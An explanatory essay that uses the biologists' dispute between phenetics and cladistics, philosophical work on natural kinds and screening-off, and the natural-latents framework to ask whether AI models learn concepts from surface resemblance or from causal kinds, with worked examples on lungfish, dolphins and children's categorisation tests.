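# Surface similarity and causal kinds in the concepts AI systems learn

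## What did biologists dispute about grouping by similarity or by descent?

An AI model trained on photographs, text or DNA sequences treats some inputs as alike and others as different, and researchers loosely call the resulting groupings its concepts. These concepts may follow how things look, or they may follow causal kinds, which are categories whose members share properties because a common cause or mechanism produces them. From the late 1950s to the 1980s, biologists had a very similar dispute about whether to classify organisms by resemblance or by ancestry. It produced exact definitions and a good account of how resemblance misleads.

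The dispute took place within systematics, the branch of biology that sorts organisms into groups, names the groups and works out their relationships. Systematists call any such group a taxon, from a single species to all mammals. Three schools competed. Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall similarity, comparing many features and giving none special weight. Cladists grouped them by descent from a common ancestor. Evolutionary taxonomists, the established school, wanted a classification to reflect both descent and how much each lineage had changed.

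### The three schools

Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson were the leading evolutionary taxonomists. In *Systematics and the Origin of Species* (1942), Mayr treated classification as a way to study how species form, not just to identify specimens. Simpson's *Principles of Animal Taxonomy* (1961) came closer to describing taxonomists' everyday work. According to Sterner (2014), in *Well-Structured Biology*, Simpson's description amounts to eight steps, from selecting organisms through comparing their characteristics to ranking and naming the groups, and Simpson admitted that in practice these involve a good deal of "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking". Taxonomists used anatomy, fossils and geography as evidence, and an expert on each group decided which features mattered most.

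The best argument for this school concerns lineages that have changed a great deal. The closest living relatives of crocodiles are birds, not lizards. But the bird lineage acquired feathers and flight, while crocodiles and lizards kept much of an older body plan. A classification that records only the order of branching leaves out that difference, and Mayr thought a useful classification should include it.

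The pheneticists objected to relying on expert judgment to classify organisms. Robert Sokal, who had been studying DDT resistance in houseflies, started his side of the movement with an incautious remark at an informal lunch seminar. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of his life, he suggested that statistical methods could classify insects more reliably than an authority who declares the shape of the genitalia a better guide than the length of the wing. The systematists in the room disagreed strongly, and one of them, the bee specialist Charles Michener, agreed to a challenge to compare Sokal's approach with his own conclusions.

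Peter Sneath, a microbiologist in London, reached the same position by studying bacteria. He wanted to know how many species there were in *Chromobacterium*, a poorly known genus, and found very little logic in how taxonomists made classifications. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that deciding how much weight to give each attribute seemed intractable until he realized that the weights should be equal. He reasoned that an attribute seems important because it correlates with other attributes. Feathers, for example, seem important because they occur with beaks, wishbones and many other features. If the taxonomist counts all of those features too, feathers don't need extra weight.

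Sokal and Sneath published *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* in 1963. In their procedure, a taxonomist records the state of many characters in each organism. A character is a feature that varies, such as body covering, and its states are the forms it takes, such as hair or scales. A computer then calculates a similarity score for every pair of organisms. In the simplest case, the score is the number of characters on which the two match divided by the number compared. A clustering algorithm joins the most similar organisms first, then joins the clusters, producing a tree diagram of resemblance called a phenogram.

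There were two good arguments for working this way. The first was that a taxonomist who weights characters according to a theory of a group's evolution, and then infers the group's evolution from the classification, is reasoning in a circle. Evidence about evolution was also often missing. Sterner describes how the zoologist A. J. Cain, working on land snails with few available fossils, came to distrust evolutionary classifications built on poor data and unexamined ideas about which characters mattered. He and G. A. Harrison arrived at equal weighting independently of Sokal and Sneath. The second argument was statistical. Sokal and Sneath regarded characters as a sample from a much larger population of traits, ultimately contained in the genome, so a classification should stabilize as the sample grows. It probably does, but the stable classification doesn't necessarily match the order of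 descent.

Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, founded the cladistic school with a 1950 book that reached most English-speaking readers only in 1966. He accepted similarity as evidence that some members of a group are more closely related to each other than to the rest, but only when they share a derived character state. A state is ancestral if the group's last common ancestor already had it, and derived if it arose later, in one of the branches. Which states count as derived depends on the group under study. Hair is derived among vertebrates, where it marks out the mammals, but ancestral among mammals, so it does not help decide whether a cow is more closely related to a bat or to a mouse.

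Cladists usually infer which state is ancestral by looking at an outgroup, a relative that branched off before the group's last common ancestor lived. A state that the outgroup shares with part of the group is probably the older one. This is an inference about history, and the pheneticists' charge of circularity applies to it. Hennig answered that a systematist can check a proposed tree against anatomy, geography and other evidence, correct it, and check again. He conceded that this looks logically circular but denied that it is a defect in practical research, where every premise is uncertain. That seems a fair reply, though it gives up the pheneticists' hope of a method that needs no theory.

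The strongest argument for cladistics is that species descended from their ancestors in one particular way. If two taxonomists disagree about whether two species share a more recent ancestor with each other than with a third, at least one of them is wrong, whereas they can weigh "amount of change" differently without either being wrong. Biologists can also use descent to predict features that nobody has examined yet.

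The schools had more in common than their polemics suggest. The essay *Two kinds of natural classification and hybrid classifications* points out that pheneticists and evolutionary taxonomists both grouped organisms by similarity but disagreed about which similarities to measure. Hennig's rule is another answer to that question.

### Homology and the kinds of group

Systematists call similarity that comes from inheritance homology. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous because all three descend, with modification, from the forelimb of a common ancestor. In convergent evolution, similar traits instead arise separately in different lineages, often because the lineages face similar demands. The textbook *Cladistics* gives the wings of birds and beetles as an example. A bird's wing consists of bones, muscles, blood vessels and feathers. A beetle has two pairs of membranous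 wings, but the front pair has hardened and isn't used for flying. Having wings is therefore a poor reason to group birds with beetles.

Both ancestral and derived states can be homologous, so homology alone does not show which species are most closely related. A trout and a cow inherited their backbones from the same ancestor as every other vertebrate, so their backbones are not evidence that they are more closely related to each other than to other vertebrates.

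These ideas led to names for three kinds of group. A monophyletic group, such as mammals, consists of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Merck's *The Pattern of Evolution* calls this standard non-arbitrary because it rests strictly on common descent. A paraphyletic group contains an ancestor and only some of its descendants. The everyday group "fish" is paraphyletic, since the last common ancestor of all fish was also an ancestor of frogs, birds and cows, which the word excludes. A polyphyletic group, such as "winged animals", collects members from separate branches and leaves out their common ancestor. Cladists give formal names only to monophyletic groups. Evolutionary taxonomists also rejected polyphyletic groups, but they kept paraphyletic ones, such as reptiles without birds, to show how far the excluded lineage has changed.

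### A goldfish, a lungfish and a cow

A small invented data set shows how two of the schools can classify the same animals differently. Lungfish are freshwater fish with lungs, and they are more closely related to cows than to goldfish. The table scores the three animals on ten characters, each either ancestral (0) or derived (1).

| Characters | Goldfish | Lungfish | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
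| 3 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lungfish and the cow share two derived states. The cow has six more of its own, and the goldfish and the lungfish have one each.

A pheneticist counts matching characters. Goldfish and lungfish match on six of the ten (3 to 8), lungfish and cow on three (1, 2 and 9), and goldfish and cow on only one (10). Grouping by overall similarity therefore pairs the two fish.

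A cladist ignores the six matches between the fish because they are shared ancestral states, which both fish have simply kept unchanged. Only the lungfish and the cow share any derived states, in characters 1 and 2, so the cladist groups them together. Counting evolutionary changes gives the same answer. If the lungfish and the cow are closest relatives, each of the ten characters needs one change, for a total of ten. If the two fish are closest relatives, characters 1 and 2 each need two changes, and the total is twelve. Choosing the tree with the fewest changes is called maximum parsimony.

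The pheneticist went wrong because the lineages changed at unequal rates. In this table, the two fish match on the six characters where only the cow changed. The lungfish and the cow match on only three characters, two where they share a derived state and one where only the goldfish changed. Overall similarity therefore pairs the two fish. If the cow's lineage had changed only once on its own, and the other five characters had stayed ancestral in all three animals, the lungfish and the cow would match on eight characters and every other pair on six, so overall similarity would give the correct answer. Resemblance is a decent guide to descent when lineages change at about the same pace.

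Measuring more characters does not correct the error. If a thousand characters divide in the same proportions as these ten, the fish match on 600 and the lungfish and cow on 300, so the wrong grouping appears better supported.

Grouping dolphins with sharks is a mistake with a different source. Both have a streamlined body, a fin on the back and flattened limbs or fins for steering. The dolphin did not inherit this shape from their last common ancestor, since its more recent ancestors walked on land. The shape evolved separately in these fast swimmers, through convergent evolution. Grouping animals by it produces a polyphyletic group, whereas the goldfish-lungfish error produces a paraphyletic one.

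Counting more characters usually helps when convergent evolution has made distantly related animals look alike. Dolphins breathe air, produce milk and have the skeleton of a mammal, so a pheneticist who counts several hundred features will group the dolphin with the cow. Cladists are not automatically protected from convergence. Someone who scores "fin on the back" as the same character in a dolphin and a fish has entered a false homology into the table, and only the combined evidence of the other characters, or a closer look at the anatomy, will expose it.

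### How the dispute ended

The biologists' own example used a salmon in place of the goldfish. In the late 1970s the argument spread from specialist periodicals to *Nature*, where Gardiner and colleagues published a reply in 1979 defending the grouping of the lungfish with the cow rather than with the salmon. Bockmann, de Carvalho and de Carvalho (2013), in *The salmon, the lungfish (or the coelacanth) and the cow*, say that the cladists "won" by showing that neither mere similarity nor a shared level of adaptation was decisive evidence of kinship.

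Early studies of different genes gave conflicting results about the lungfish. Some placed it closest to land vertebrates, some placed the coelacanth (a deep-sea fish from the same broad lineage) closest, and others paired the two fish with each other. The 2021 study *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates* compared 697 genes across ten vertebrates, along with a separate set of conserved DNA that does not code for proteins. Both data sets placed lungfish as the closest living relatives of land vertebrates, with a last common ancestor about 420 million years ago.

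Haber, a philosopher of biology, writes that almost all systematists today are cladists in the broad sense that they share the goal of building trees of descent. Kranke (2024), in *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees*, argues that no school simply defeated the others. On her account, molecular phylogenetics, the reconstruction of descent from DNA and protein sequences, arose independently of systematics and easily absorbed elements of both phenetics and cladistics because both suited its quantitative style. Biologists now use phenograms as well as cladograms (the cladists' tree diagrams) to represent evolutionary relationships. The two accounts are compatible. The cladists won the argument about what a classification should represent, but many of the pheneticists' methods are still used to construct it.

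That survival is why some systematists still call molecular methods phenetic. The charge best fits distance methods, which reduce each pair of sequences to a single number, the distance between them, and build a tree from the table of distances. *Methods of Classification* (2011) gives the cladist objection that such a number merges ancestral similarity, shared derived similarity and similarity from convergent evolution. Students still learn distance methods. The University of Hohenheim's course notes, *Phylogenetic analysis* (2025), cover a clustering method called UPGMA alongside parsimony and maximum likelihood. UPGMA joins the closest pair, averages that pair's distances to everything else, and repeats. Applied to the ten characters above, with the number of mismatches as the distance, it joins goldfish and lungfish at a distance of 4 and adds the cow last, the same mistake a pheneticist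 makes by grouping on overall similarity.

Yet the objection proves less than it appears to, because a table of distances can contain more than its smallest entry. Add a shark to the example as an outgroup, with the ancestral state for all ten characters. It then differs from the goldfish on 1 character, from the lungfish on 3 and from the cow on 8. There are three ways to divide the four animals into two pairs, and each has a total distance:

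- shark with goldfish, lungfish with cow: 1 + 7 = 8
- shark with lungfish, goldfish with cow: 3 + 9 = 12
- shark with cow, goldfish with lungfish: 8 + 4 = 12

The correct division has the smallest total because it is the only one in which both distances avoid the stretch of the tree that separates the pairs. Half the gap between the totals, (12 − 8) / 2 = 2, is the number of changes on that stretch. These changes are the two derived states that lungfish and cow share. Neighbour-joining, another distance method in the Hohenheim notes, uses the same additive arithmetic and so tolerates unequal rates. The arithmetic fails when convergent evolution or repeated change at one site makes distances smaller than the number of changes that took place.

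Maximum likelihood is further from phenetics. It uses an explicit model of how sequences change and searches for the tree under which the observed sequences are most probable, so it treats similarity as something that evolutionary history must explain. Haber defends such statistical methods against the cladists Mark Siddall and Arnold Kluge. Other complaints concern biologists' attitudes more than their algorithms. Bockmann and colleagues object to biologists who prefer a molecular tree to an anatomical one simply because it rests on more characters. They accept the lungfish's position in one large genome study, but suspect that convergent molecular changes in air-breathing animals may have inflated the support for it. In bacteriology, where Sneath began, LPSN's *Phylogenetic inference* warns that taxonomists are inconsistent when they infer a tree by phylogenetic methods and then interpret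 individual traits on phenetic principles.

### The same question about a neural network

Sokal and Sneath turned each organism into a list of numbers so that a computer could measure the distance between any two. The neural networks behind most current AI also turn their inputs into lists of numbers. The main difference is that no taxonomist chooses which characters to measure.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. For example, a network that names the animal in a photograph might take as input a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, represented by 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, with the parameters as weights, and applies a simple non-linear operation to the sums. The results go to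 the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label.

At first the parameters are random, and so are the scores. During training, the network processes a batch of photographs, and a formula called the loss function measures how far its scores are from the correct labels. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of batches, the scores become accurate. Many networks learn without labels by predicting a missing part of the input, such as the next word of a text or a hidden stretch of a DNA sequence. Their predictions are compared with the actual missing part.

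This procedure does not specify which features the network should use, so the network can use any that lower the loss. It may come to depend on surface features, such as colour, texture, background or wording. Surface features can be read directly off the input, whether or not they reflect what makes the thing what it is.

An input's embedding is the list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, that an intermediate layer produces for it. Researchers can measure the distance between two embeddings, much as a pheneticist measured the distance between two bees, to find which inputs lie close together. But a network does not weight its features equally, so its embeddings need not reproduce overall similarity. It also has no outgroup and is not instructed to look for derived states. As the shark calculation suggests, grouping inputs by their nearest neighbours could give different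 results from grouping them by the full pattern of distances.

A network's training distribution is the source of its training examples, including how often each kind of example occurs and which features tend to occur together. Researchers call data out-of-distribution when its statistics differ from those of the training data. For a network that learned from daytime photographs of European wildlife, night-time pictures from a forest in Borneo are out-of-distribution. A feature that reliably occurred with a label during training may not do so in the new pictures.

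The biologists' dispute raises a similar question about trained models. A model may give two inputs similar embeddings because they resemble each other, overall or in a few surface features, or because the same kind of cause produced them. On the training distribution, both ways of grouping can lead to the same correct labels, just as overall similarity and shared descent group most animals the same way. The two give different results for cases like the lungfish, and such cases may be more common out-of-distribution.

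## What is a causal kind, and what does it predict that resemblance does not?

A pheneticist could calculate how similar two animals were only after someone had listed the characters to compare, and a different list would have given different scores. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that all talk of similarity had this defect, and in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things are alike in some way, so calling them similar has no definite meaning until someone specifies how they are alike. The word "similar" then becomes superfluous, since saying that two suitcases are similar in weight just means that they weigh about the same.

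Which similarities matter depends on the purpose. At an airport check-in desk, a spectator may compare bags by colour and shape, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination. Goodman also imagined three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water with a drop of red dye. The water and the acid look alike, but a thirsty person should group the water with the dyed water.

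Prediction has the same problem. Suppose a scientist's measurements of pressure and volume all fall on a straight line. A new measurement would be like the earlier ones even if it fell off that line, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. "The future will be like the past" is therefore true whatever happens, so it doesn't help us decide what to expect.

### The ugly duckling theorem

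Counting shared properties fails as a measure of similarity if every property counts. Goodman made this argument, and the physicist Satosi Watanabe gave it its best-known form in 1969. Membership of any group of objects can serve as a property. A tuna, a dolphin and a cow can form eight groups, including the empty group and the group of all three. The tuna and the dolphin both belong to two of these groups (the pair of them, and all three animals) and are both outside another two (the empty group, and the cow alone). They therefore match on four properties out of eight, and so do the other two pairs. In general, *n* objects form 2ⁿ groups, and any two objects match on exactly half of them.

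The ugly duckling theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

Even if we reject "being either the tuna or the cow" as a real feature and start only from features such as fins and milk, logical combinations of those are features too. On fins and milk alone, the tuna and the cow do not match at all, while the dolphin matches each of them once. But the tuna and the cow both have exactly one of the two, and the dolphin does not. Each of the four possible types of animal can receive a yes or a no, so there are 16 such combinations, and any two animals of different types match on exactly eight of them.

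Some features therefore have to count for more than others. Sokal and Sneath gave equal weight to every character on their list, but that meant giving zero weight to everything they left off. Similarity can still be useful despite the theorem. *Similarity After Goodman* (Decock and Douven, 2011) uses psychologists' formal models of similarity to argue that Goodman's critique is insightful but does not justify dismissing the notion. Goodman himself accepted that comparisons of hues or pitches could yield a standard measure, at least under laboratory conditions. Distances between a neural network's embeddings are also well defined, because training has fixed the respects in which things are compared and the weight of each, but this leaves open which respects are worth choosing.

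### Natural kinds

In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), W. V. Quine describes humans' sense of similarity as part of their animal inheritance. Natural selection presumably favoured it because it fitted regularities in nature well enough to support simple predictions. It changes as a person grows up, and in science it gives way to standards of similarity that depend on hypotheses. For example, gold and pyrite (fool's gold) look alike, but chemists classify them as different substances.

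John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought his field could do without an answer to this question. He wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI requires solving some philosophical problems and evading others, and this seemed to be one to evade. That was reasonable when programmers wrote a program's categories by hand, but a network that learns its own features has to weight them somehow.

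Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if it "reflects the structure of the natural world" rather than human interests and actions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Kinds*, 2008). The usual sign is that one can generalize from some members to the rest. *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2015) contrasts gold with dirt. Anyone who knows that a sample is gold can infer that it melts at 1337 K and has a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. Dirt may be sand, oil or soot, so someone who knows only that a sample is dirt can infer little more than that it is unwanted where it is.

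Categories that support prediction must fit the causes at work. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces this point to a difficulty in John Locke. If a substance's behavior depends on its microscopic structure, but people draw the boundaries between substances arbitrarily, they have no reason to expect the next sample to have the same structure, and so no reason to expect it to behave the same way. The category "gene" has to fit the causes closely, whereas people can define "fish fork" more or less as they like.

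Boyd argues that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, which consist of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that keep them together. No single property has to be present in every member. Khalidi does not require a stabilizing mechanism. On his view, a kind has a small set of core properties that cause many others, which he calls derivative, and these may cause still others. Both philosophers describe what this reference calls causal kinds, but their accounts do not fit every example equally well.

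Khalidi's account works best for gold. The core is atomic number 79 and one of the few mass numbers that make the nucleus stable enough to last. When many such atoms are packed together under ordinary conditions, these properties produce gold's colour, density and melting point. Boyd's account fits poorly because nothing resembling a feedback mechanism holds the properties in balance, and Khalidi thinks Boyd never meant it for chemical elements.

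Boyd treats species as the paradigm of a causal kind. An albino tiger is still a tiger, though it lacks the usual coat. Interbreeding spreads genes through the population and so keeps the typical traits together. Boyd's account also predicts borderline cases, because a new species arises through intermediate populations. Khalidi has to extend his account slightly to cover species, because biologists define them mainly by their history, and in some species males and females have very few traits in common. He calls such categories etiological kinds and argues that they still reflect causal structure, since they support inferences about the past.

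Bacterial and viral infections can cause the same symptoms, but antibiotics work only on the bacterial ones. Grouping infections by cause therefore predicts the effect of treatment better than grouping them by resemblance. Depression is a less clear case. In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire discusses a model in which either a depressed mood or feelings of guilt can lead to suicidal thoughts, so a doctor cannot tell from the diagnosis which of them caused those thoughts in a particular patient. Lemeire concludes that a kind explains one of its properties only if it has a single cause, or a single combination of causes, for that property. Depression may fail this test even if its symptoms reliably occur together.

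### Is stable resemblance enough?

The philosopher Matthew Slater argues that a theory of kinds doesn't need causes. He compares a kind to a clique of five friends at a shopping mall. Someone who sees three of them can expect the other two to be nearby without knowing why they spend time together. On this view, a kind is useful because its properties cluster and would still cluster if circumstances were different, whatever the reason for the clustering.

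Lemeire concedes the point for prediction but not for explanation or for deciding what belongs to a kind. Suppose that a virus causes inflammation, which causes fever, which causes sweating. A patient has a fever and is sweating, but has no inflammation. The virus causes fever only through inflammation, so this fever probably has another source, and the sweating comes from the fever. Someone who merely counted symptoms would find two of the three and be too confident that the patient has the virus.

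The concession about prediction may also be too generous. Slater requires that properties *would* stay together in other circumstances, and a learner's data show only that they have stayed together so far. Two clusters can look equally tight in the data even if only one would hold together when circumstances change. The learner needs to know something about what holds each cluster together to tell them apart in advance.

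### Screening-off

Probability theory describes more exactly what a common cause contributes. In the essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Zack M. Davis applies it to dolphins using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Arrows run from dolphin DNA, at the root, to the blowhole, the flippers and the animal's other features. Seeing a blowhole makes it more likely that an animal is a dolphin, and therefore that it has flippers. But if you already know that the animal is a dolphin, the blowhole provides no further information about the flippers.

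The common cause is then said to screen off each effect from the other. If *C* is the cause and *A* and *B* are its effects,

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

That is, *A* and *B* are independent once *C* is known. The equation holds only if nothing else connects them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A survey records 100 finned swimmers. Eighty are fish, all from the branch that includes salmon and tuna, and 20 are cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises). The two lineages typically have opposite states of some trait that nobody has looked at yet, and 95% of the animals in each lineage have its typical state.

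Someone who knows only that an animal is a finned swimmer should always guess the state most fish have. That guess is right for 76 of the 80 fish and 1 of the 20 cetaceans, or 77% of the time. Someone who knows each animal's lineage is right 95% of the time.

Guessing from the broader category has two weaknesses that aren't visible in the average. Most of the wrong guesses are about cetaceans, for which the guess is right only 5% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the mix of animals. In waters with 20 fish and 80 cetaceans, the same guess would be right for 19 fish and 4 cetaceans, so accuracy would drop to 23%. Guessing from lineage would still be right 95% of the time.

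Screening-off appears when two unseen traits follow this pattern independently within each lineage. In the original survey, 23% of the animals have the cetacean state of the second trait. Among the 23 animals with the cetacean state of the first trait (19 cetaceans and 4 fish), about 79% also have the cetacean state of the second. The first trait is therefore a strong clue to the second among finned swimmers as a whole, but it is no help among cetaceans alone, where the second trait takes its typical state 95% of the time whatever the state of the first.

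An observer still infers an animal's lineage from resemblance. One trait typical of cetaceans raises the probability that the animal is a cetacean from 20% to 83%, and two raise it to 99%. The observer can then predict traits that weren't used to identify the animal. Davis's list for dolphins includes warm blood, eyelids, nursing their young and sleeping with half the brain at a time. Classifying the animal only as a "finned swimmer" would predict little beyond fins and swimming.

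A category has to be the right size to screen off a correlation between properties. "Mammal" is too broad to screen off the correlation between blowholes and flippers, because the two still tend to occur together among mammals. Not every causal kind has the simple form of Davis's graph. If a core property causes a second property and the second causes a third, the second and third can remain correlated even when the core is known. In Khalidi's example of polymers, the long molecules pack unevenly, the uneven packing keeps the material from fully crystallizing, and the incomplete crystallization makes it stiffer.

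### The case for calling a dolphin a fish

Davis was answering Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. In 2021 Soares posted a half-joking thread in favour of counting dolphins as fish, and later gave serious reasons. He wrote that adaptations to life in the sea form a real cluster, and that people used to have a word for it. He saw no general reason to classify the living things around him by ancestry. He cared more about what belongs on a fruit pizza than about what is anatomically analogous to an apple. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had argued in 2014 that categories serve purposes, so people with different purposes can draw different boundaries without either making a factual mistake. For example, an official in charge of fishing boats might sensibly group whales with fish.

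Dupré's *Are Whales Fish?* supports part of this from the philosophy of biology. He argues that "fish" and "whale" are words of ordinary language, and that biologists have no coherent group that matches either. Dolphins are more closely related to toothed whales than baleen whales are, yet people don't call dolphins whales, apparently because they are too small. The dictionary defines fish as cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, which sounds scientific but is inaccurate. Some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only 10% of its oxygen through its gills. Children could just as well learn that whales are "mammalian fish", and they would still learn that whales suckle their young.

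Davis accepts that "finned swimmer" may be all that someone watching a nature documentary needs. A vet needs more than resemblance, and so does a runner with a sore ankle, because a sprain and a stress fracture can hurt equally but need different treatment. Davis also accepts paraphyletic words such as "fish", "monkey" and "reptile", for much the same reason as the evolutionary taxonomists, but he objects to counting dolphins as fish because that would make "fish" polyphyletic.

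The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. A person's purpose determines which properties they want to predict, and the world determines which category predicts them. Dupré mentions a case in which a nineteenth-century New York court had to decide whether a tax on fish oil covered whale oil. No fact about whale anatomy could settle what the tax was for. But "finned swimmer" is a poor predictor of whether an animal produces milk, whatever the purpose of the classification.

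In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2018) makes a similar distinction for clustering algorithms. Some researchers want to discover real structure, such as the boundaries between species, while others only want to divide data conveniently, for instance to organize a database. Those seeking real structure must still decide what would count as real and how it should appear in the data. For example, a method that penalizes large distances within a cluster is a poor choice for species whose members vary widely in size or geographical range.

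### Is shared selection pressure a common cause?

Trees and crabs support Soares's position better than dolphins do. Many separate plant lineages have evolved into trees, and several crustacean lineages have evolved a crab's body plan. Both groups are polyphyletic, yet both words are useful, and Davis allows for them. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, asks whether biological classifications are natural because they represent form and function or because they capture evolutionary history. If natural kinds are causal kinds, both answers can be right, because form and function have causes too.

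Water resists the movement of tuna and dolphins in the same way, and selection for fast swimming favours a streamlined shape in both. They share a common cause in the sense that the same type of cause acted on each lineage. Shared descent is a common cause in a stricter sense, since relatives inherit their traits from one ancestral population. Either can be enough for prediction. Someone who discovers an unknown fast swimmer, even on another planet, could reasonably expect it to be streamlined. Lemeire mentions stable selective forces among the mechanisms that can hold a species' properties together, and such forces can also act across species.

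Causal kinds differ in how many properties their cause affects. Selection for swimming shapes the traits that affect swimming, but it has no direct effect on whether an animal produces milk. Lineages can also evolve different ways to swim, so a tuna beats its tail from side to side and a dolphin beats its tail up and down. Descent passes on a whole genome, including many details that are unrelated to each other. "Cetacean" therefore supports far more predictions than "fast swimmer", although both are causal kinds. The swimmer category may still be the better guide to body shape, since a dolphin is shaped more like a tuna than like a cow, its closer relative.

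Descent is thus only one source of causal kinds, and outside biology it is often not the important one. Manufacturers copy chair designs, but a designer can combine a Danish backrest with an office chair's wheels, so the history of chairs is more like a web than a tree. Chairs share features mainly because of their function, which is to support a seated person. Khalidi thinks that function accounts for most of the causal profile of artefacts. He imagines a billionaire who orders thousands of identical widgets for no purpose. The widgets share a blueprint, but he doubts that they form a natural kind, because their properties do not cause anything further as a group. He also notes that some institutions, such as parliaments, spread by copying, while others, such as money, seem to have arisen independently in different societies. This difference is much like the one between shared descent and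 convergent evolution.

The analogy with biology holds only in part for diseases. Influenza viruses have a family tree, but a patient's fever does not, and a broken ankle involves no lineage at all. Lies fit it even less. The same sentence can be a lie from one speaker and an honest mistake from another. It is a lie when the speaker believes it is false and wants someone else to believe it. Resemblance between sentences cannot capture these causes, but they do affect things such as how the speaker behaves when contrary evidence turns up.

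### Natural abstractions and natural latents

A theory of kinds that covers chairs and lies as well as cetaceans cannot rely on ancestry. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general theory, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that each part of the world influences distant parts mostly through a small amount of summary information. On this view, concepts are those summaries, so many different kinds of mind, human or artificial, will learn roughly the same ones.

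Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) puts a version of this into mathematics. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, as a naturalist might use "cetacean" to explain a skull and a tail. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given the latent, the observed parts are independent of one another. This is screening-off.
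- **Redundancy.** The latent can be worked out from any one of the parts, or, when there are many, from what remains after leaving one out.

The survey of finned swimmers shows what each condition excludes. "Finned swimmer" fails mediation because the two traits remain correlated among finned swimmers. An individual's complete DNA sequence may mediate, but it fails redundancy because nobody could reconstruct the whole sequence from the skull alone or the tail alone. Lineage comes close to meeting both conditions. The traits are independent within a lineage, and a few of them are enough to identify it.

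The central result follows from a short argument, at least when both conditions hold exactly. Let *M* be any variable that makes skull and tail independent once it is fixed, and let *R* be any variable that a naturalist could read off either the skull alone or the tail alone. Once *M* is fixed, the value of *R* read from the skull is independent of the value read from the tail. But the two values are always equal, and quantities that are both independent and always equal cannot vary, so *M* determines *R*.

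If two observers expect the same observations but explain them with different theories, and each theory contains a natural latent for skull and tail, then each observer can translate the other's concept. The first observer's latent mediates and the second's is redundant, so the first determines the second. By the same argument, the second determines the first. *Natural Latents* proves that mediation and redundancy are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee this kind of translation. It also applies the result to scientific change. If a new theory makes the same predictions as an old one about some parts of the world, a concept that is a natural latent over those parts in the old theory will have a counterpart in the new one. Biology may offer an example. Davis points out that Aristotle listed cetaceans separately from fish more than two thousand years before anyone could have explained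 the difference by descent.

Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitive reasons to expect natural latents in trained networks, but the theorem does not establish that networks will contain them, so this has to be tested by experiment. A natural latent contains the least information that still mediates between the parts, which makes it useful for predicting one part from another when a system has limited capacity. It also contains the most information that is redundantly available, so a system could still recover it when any single input is missing or unreliable.

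Natural latents also differ from causal kinds because both conditions concern probabilities, so what counts as a natural latent depends on the data. In a collection of photographs, every cetacean, and no fish, might appear beside the railing of the same research ship. If each picture is divided into animal and background, "cetacean beside a railing" can be inferred from either part, and it makes the two parts independent if nothing else links them. Two networks trained on the collection could both learn this concept and translate it perfectly, yet both could fail on a dolphin photographed from the beach.

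## How can one tell which of the two a model has learned?

One can seldom tell from accuracy on ordinary data whether a model follows surface features or causes, because the two usually occur together there. For example, the two networks that learned "cetacean beside a railing" would do well on any new photograph from the same ship.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of sea animals, 980 of fish and 20 of dolphins. A network that labels every streamlined animal with a fin as a fish gets 98% right. So does a network that classifies by lineage but mislabels 2% of the pictures at random. On the dolphins alone, the first network scores zero and the second about 98%. Overall accuracy would not distinguish them even on a larger test set with the same mix of animals, so researchers have to choose cases where the two rules give different answers, or look inside the model.

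### Dissociation tests

A dissociation test uses cases where surface features and causal structure point to different answers. Psychologists developed such tests to find out whether young children classify things by appearance alone.

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, showed four-year-olds 20 sets of three pictures. One set contained a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked more like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish", explained that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe while the dolphin pops above the water, and asked how the shark breathes. A child who relies on appearance should say that the shark pops above the water, and a child who relies on category should say that it stays underwater. Adults' ratings of similarity in appearance confirmed that the pictures suited this test. On a seven-point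 scale, the look-alike pairs averaged 5.5 and the same-category pairs 2.5.

The 19 children who took this test chose by category 68% of the time. Undergraduates who answered harder questions about similar sets did so 86% of the time. In one control group, the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin", so that name and looks agreed, and children gave the expected answer 88% of the time. In another, children saw only the shark and heard no facts about the other animals. They were right 53% of the time, about chance, so they did not already know the answers. Appearance somewhat misled the children in the main test, but seven of them chose consistently by category and none consistently by appearance.

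A learner that understands causes should not rely on category for everything. A shark's weight depends more on its size than on whether it is a fish. When Gelman and Markman asked other children about such properties, category choices fell to 49%, although four of the 20 children still chose consistently by category. A test that includes only properties the category determines cannot detect this overreliance on category.

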